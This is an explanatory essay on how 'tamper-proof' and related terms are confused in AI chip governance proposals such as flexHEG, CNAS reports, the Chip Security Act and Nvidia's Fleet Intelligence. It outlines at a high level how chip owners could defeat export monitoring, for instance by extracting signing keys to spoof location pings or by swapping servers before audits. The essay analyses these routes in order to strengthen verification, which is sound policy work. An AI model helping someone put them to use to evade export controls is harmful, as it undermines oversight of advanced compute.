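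States that buy chips also have reason to distrust the protections, because a foreign designer could hide a means of sabotage in them. Petrie and Aarne compare this risk to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. One solution would be to nest two enclosures, each designed and made by a different group of countries. Alternatively, each group could build the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to build them well. Aarne and Petrie think the second approach would be too risky for the guarantee processor, because whoever made the processor could hide a flaw that let them restrict the rival's chips.

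### Making cheating cost more than it gains

Petrie and Aarne don't expect flexHEG to withstand every attack. They consider it secure enough if cheating would leave most actors worse off in most circumstances. Tamper protection would contribute to this, along with inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a poor precedent. It has been cited on the claim that surprise inspections made secret violations harder for the United States and the Soviet Union, but the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it.

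The approach is also less convincing when a state could gain a great deal by cheating. MIRI warns that countries would have extreme incentives to cheat secretly on an agreement to restrict superintelligence, especially if they believed others were cheating.

Combining several methods would make discovery more likely. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification:

1. security features built into AI chips
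2. network taps that intercept data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure things such as power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work

Some researchers argue that a full version of any one of the six layers could verify compliance, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat unnoticed. If each layer had only a 30% chance of exposing a violation, and the layers were fully independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88%.

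The three hardware layers may share a weakness, because they all depend on physical protection. The built-in features need tamper-proofing on the chip, the network taps need physically secure computers to analyse their data, and the sensor layer needs tamper-proof server enclosures, which nobody has yet developed. If a state defeated all these protections, only the three layers that rely on people would remain, and the chance of discovery in this example would fall to 66%.

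Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. Fixing a flaw in the chips' built-in security features could also be expensive, because it could mean replacing millions of chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Some of the external devices could instead be added to existing chips. The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a state needs and how loyal they are. Altering thousands of chips would probably require more accomplices than stealing one model.

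*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, describes a system that relies less on tamper protection. It could use existing hardware and would not need a chip that both sides trust. Seals and signing keys could help but would never be the only defence. Guards, access controls and inspections would ensure that the monitoring equipment was correctly installed and wired. These measures require continuing access to the data centre, which a state could withdraw.

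## Where do policy proposals confuse the terms?

In its 2024 report, CNAS proposed introducing protections in stages. Chipmakers would first update the firmware of exported chips to add an early form of operating licence, tied to the terms of the export licence. CNAS saw this as an extra precaution for shipments to places where smuggling is likely. Next, chipmakers would make chips tamper-evident, which CNAS thought could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations of chips would move toward "full 'tamper-proofing' to make physical inspections less necessary".

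CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. That range covers both tamper evidence and tamper-proofing, which require very different engineering. Petrie and Aarne later estimated one to three years for a tamper-evident enclosure alone, so it would be rash to treat CNAS's 18 months as the time needed for a tamper-proof chip.

The stages also make tamper-proofing look like a stronger form of tamper evidence. If inspectors stopped visiting because the chips were supposedly tamper-proof, nobody would find out when an owner defeated the protection. CNAS wrote only that inspections would become "less necessary", which is defensible because it leaves room for some visits. But a government that wanted to save money on inspectors might take it to mean that visits could stop.

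### "Tamper-proof" enclosures that break the chip

CNAS also recommended research on tamper-proof enclosures, which it described as housings that "prevent the chip from being modified without compromising its operation". This could mean that modifying the chip will ruin it, which is tamper response, or that the housing blocks all modifications without interfering with the chip's normal operation, which is literal tamper-proofing.

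A chip buyer who expected an enclosure that only blocks modification would not have planned for one that can ruin the chip after a false alarm.

The flexHEG proposal began in 2024 with a similar but stricter requirement. There should be no technically viable way to bypass the chip's checks, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the device permanently inoperable. This requires tamper response and sets no limit on the attacker's budget. Later that year, *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed flexHEG as a tool for international governance, where the attacker could be a state.

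The demand was weaker by 2025. The technical part of Petrie and Aarne's *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) puts a tamper-evident enclosure first among its proposed projects. For enforcement, they still wanted an enclosure that disables the chip, but they considered the system secure enough if cheating would leave most actors worse off. Describing the 2025 design in the language of 2024 therefore overstates the security its designers claim.

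"Tamper-proof" can also blur the difference between breaking a rule and tampering with the hardware. A project listed by PL Network, an online directory of technology teams, is designing "open, tamper-proof compute hardware" that could check how people use it and "disable itself in the event of a violation". Shutting down after a violation is enforcement, but it doesn't stop an owner from cutting out the circuit that detects violations unless the hardware also responds to the cutting. The project's description is only a few sentences long, so some imprecision is understandable. Still, the tamper-proof claim can't be tested, because the description mentions a hacker with physical access to a server but not how skilled or well funded that hacker might be.

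### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, is meant to reveal smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In June 2026, Huizenga offered a later version as an addition to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

The Act had gained important support by early December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed a group of chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the defense bill. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December, and that text may differ from Huizenga's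 version.

Under Huizenga's version, the Secretary of Commerce would have one year from enactment to set rules for data-centre AI chips sent abroad. Each chip would have to be "secured by a chip security mechanism that enables reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted it. The mechanism could take several forms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by a US company, or another organisation the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
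- "pings" that check a chip's location through a trusted server
- other methods that give significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

None of the three named options makes a chip harder to tamper with. Using the word "secured" here confuses verification with prevention, since an audit that finds a chip missing doesn't bring it back or stop it from working. The usage makes sense for a law about tracking exports, but a reader could easily think that the chips themselves would be protected.

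The amendment also states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch. An enclosure that burned out the chip would surely count as such a mechanism. The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware either.

### Evidence that nobody looks for

Huizenga's amendment mentions tampering in two parts. The first concerns reports to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The final rule may require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is "evidence that a product has been subjected to tampering". According to CSIS, the 2025 bill would similarly have required exporters to report any credible evidence of tampering.

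But the amendment requires exporters to report evidence of tampering without requiring chips to be tamper-evident, so tampering may leave nothing to report. If the Secretary chose pings, nobody would have to visit the data centre. An exporter could then truthfully report no evidence of tampering even after an owner had opened every server, and officials might mistake the lack of reports for a sign that the chips were intact.

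Whether audits would help depends on how they are arranged. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. Owners with advance notice could move incriminating objects before the auditors arrived, so Rehman argues for random or very short-notice visits.

Surprise visits matter less for checking seals than for checking other evidence, because a broken seal should still be broken when the auditors arrive. But the owner could swap in an untouched server, so auditors would need to check that the chips were the same ones as before. They would also have to examine the seals closely, which the seal users in Johnston's studies rarely learned to do.

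The second passage about tampering would require the Secretary to assess possible improvements, including methods that prevent tampering, within two years of enactment and once a year for three years after that. The Secretary could require any suitable improvements within two years of completing the assessment. If officials used all the time allowed, exporters could ship chips without any required tamper protection for four years.

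The study must estimate what it would cost to tamper with chips, or otherwise get around the protections, "at-scale". This is the right thing to estimate, because a state's chances of succeeding depend heavily on that cost and few estimates have been published.

### Two kinds of attestation

Under Huizenga's amendment, a company could make "attestations", which are assurances that it still has its chips. In hardware security, an attestation is a signed message from a device. Both uses are correct in their own fields, but a reader who knows only the technical meaning might think the amendment would require chips to sign reports about themselves.

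A report from the company could be more reliable than one from the chip. To use this option, a US company or its subsidiary would have to show that it keeps continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. The data centre's guards would then work for a company the US government trusts. The hardware would need less protection because the chips would stay out of a hostile owner's hands.

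Pings depend much more on the hardware. In a typical scheme, a trusted server at a known location sends a random number to the chip, which signs it and sends it back. The server measures how long this takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that whatever signed the number is nearby. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner.

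An owner who has extracted the chip's private key could also cheat by having a computer near the server sign the numbers while the real chip runs in another country. The replies would arrive on time with valid signatures. This kind of location check is therefore only as reliable as the physical protection of the key, although the amendment describes it as a matter of secure software or firmware.

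Debate over the bill has mostly concerned whether pings are technically possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account suggests that Nvidia can build a location check, but being able to build one does not mean it would withstand tampering by an owner with a laboratory.

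### Nvidia's location software

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free tool for monitoring chips (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The company said customers were already using the tool to monitor more than 100,000 of its chips, and that it would continue to check in person that chips were still where they should be.

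Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) noted that Nvidia had given no start date. The article also cited an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

Udinmwen (2026) covered the same announcement for TechRadar in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Fleet Intelligence is software, but the page's title described it as "hardware-level location tracking", and its summary said that Nvidia "mandates hardware installation". Nvidia originally presented Fleet Intelligence as an optional service that customers would install themselves, mainly to keep their chips running efficiently.

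A small program that the operator installs on each server sends data about the chips to Nvidia. Nvidia says that on its two latest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the program also collects measurements from the chip for attestation. The chip signs them using certificates stored on the device. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. The checks run daily or on demand.

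The term "hardware-level" is therefore partly right for these newer chips, because the signature comes from the hardware. It is wrong for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, because the tool runs on those chips without attestation, according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* page.

NVIDIA also writes that these checks confirm that each chip's configuration is approved, up to date and "untampered with". This is a fair description for an operator worried about malware or a bad update, who wants the check to work and has no reason to interfere with it. But an export regulator has to worry that the operator might interfere with the check.

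The simplest way for an operator to cheat is to remove the program or unplug the server. Nvidia would then see that the chip had stopped reporting, but someone would have to visit the site to find out why.

An operator with laboratory tools might alter the chip's circuits without changing the firmware. The measurements could then still match the expected values, and the chip would pass. An operator who had extracted the signing key could send passing results for a chip that was no longer there. Fleet Intelligence offers no physical protection against either attack. It relies on technology from Nvidia's confidential computing, and Petrie and Aarne noted that Nvidia did not claim this could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

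The tool could still catch smugglers, because some will lack the skill to extract a key, and a neocloud whose chips repeatedly disappear from the record will attract attention. It makes smuggling riskier mainly for companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia.

### Sealed boxes and certified modules

Buyers and regulators can easily mistake tamper-evident packaging for a tamper-evident chip. A seal on a shipping box shows whether anyone opened the box between the factory and the customer. The customer breaks the seal to install the chip, so the packaging can't reveal any later tampering. The seal protects an honest customer from thieves and saboteurs in transit, whereas a chip licence has to be enforceable even if the customer tampers with the chip.

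Packaging seals can still help chip governance, because an intact seal is decent evidence that nobody altered the chip in transit. This matters if a state might tamper with chips on their way to a rival. But a rule that requires "tamper-evident AI chips" should specify whether tampering must remain detectable while the chips are in use.

The other mistake is to treat a certificate for protecting keys as proof of protection against a state. Nvidia's H100 is certified only to level 2 of FIPS 140-3, and even level 4 covers protecting secrets, not disabling an AI chip's computing circuits. A certificate may also not cover all the software on a device, as the attack on the IBM 4758 showed.

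### A standard for AI hardware

Loose wording matters more once legal privileges depend on it. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 RAND working paper, Kulp and Gonzales look for technical ways to exempt some advanced chips from US export restrictions. The paper discusses two mechanisms. One is offline licensing, in which the chip needs a renewable licence to keep working. The other lets each chip communicate quickly only with a fixed set of other chips, so that a buyer can't combine many small purchases into one supercomputer.

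In December 2024, CNAS (2024) made a related proposal that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and exempt exported hardware that had them from new restrictions. Chipmakers would then have a commercial reason to add the features, but also a reason to meet the definition as cheaply as possible. If the definition required only that hardware be "tamper-proof", a manufacturer could argue that a locked case and a lid switch were enough.

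O'Gara and colleagues propose standards for AI hardware inspired by FIPS. Manufacturers would build to these standards, and laboratories would test against them. The standards could also reduce confusion by requiring each claim to name the type of protection. A manufacturer would have to state, for example, that opening the enclosure leaves a visible trace but doesn't disable the chip.

Copying the four FIPS levels would not be enough, because a single number would make evidence, resistance and response look like successive levels of the same protection. It would be better to grade them separately, so that a chip could score well for tamper evidence and poorly for tamper response. A test of tamper response would also have to check that the chip can no longer compute after an attack.

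The tests would also need to assume a different attacker, the chips' owner, who may have thousands of identical units to practise on. A laboratory might take a year to break the first unit, then use the same method to break the thousandth in an hour. A useful certificate would therefore give the estimated cost of both, along with the budget and equipment the testers had. It would still be a poor guide to what an intelligence agency can do, because testers can only try the attacks they know.

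A standard can't determine who will inspect the chips. A laboratory can certify that an enclosure will show signs if someone tampers with it, but an export licence or treaty would have to give inspectors the right to examine it.
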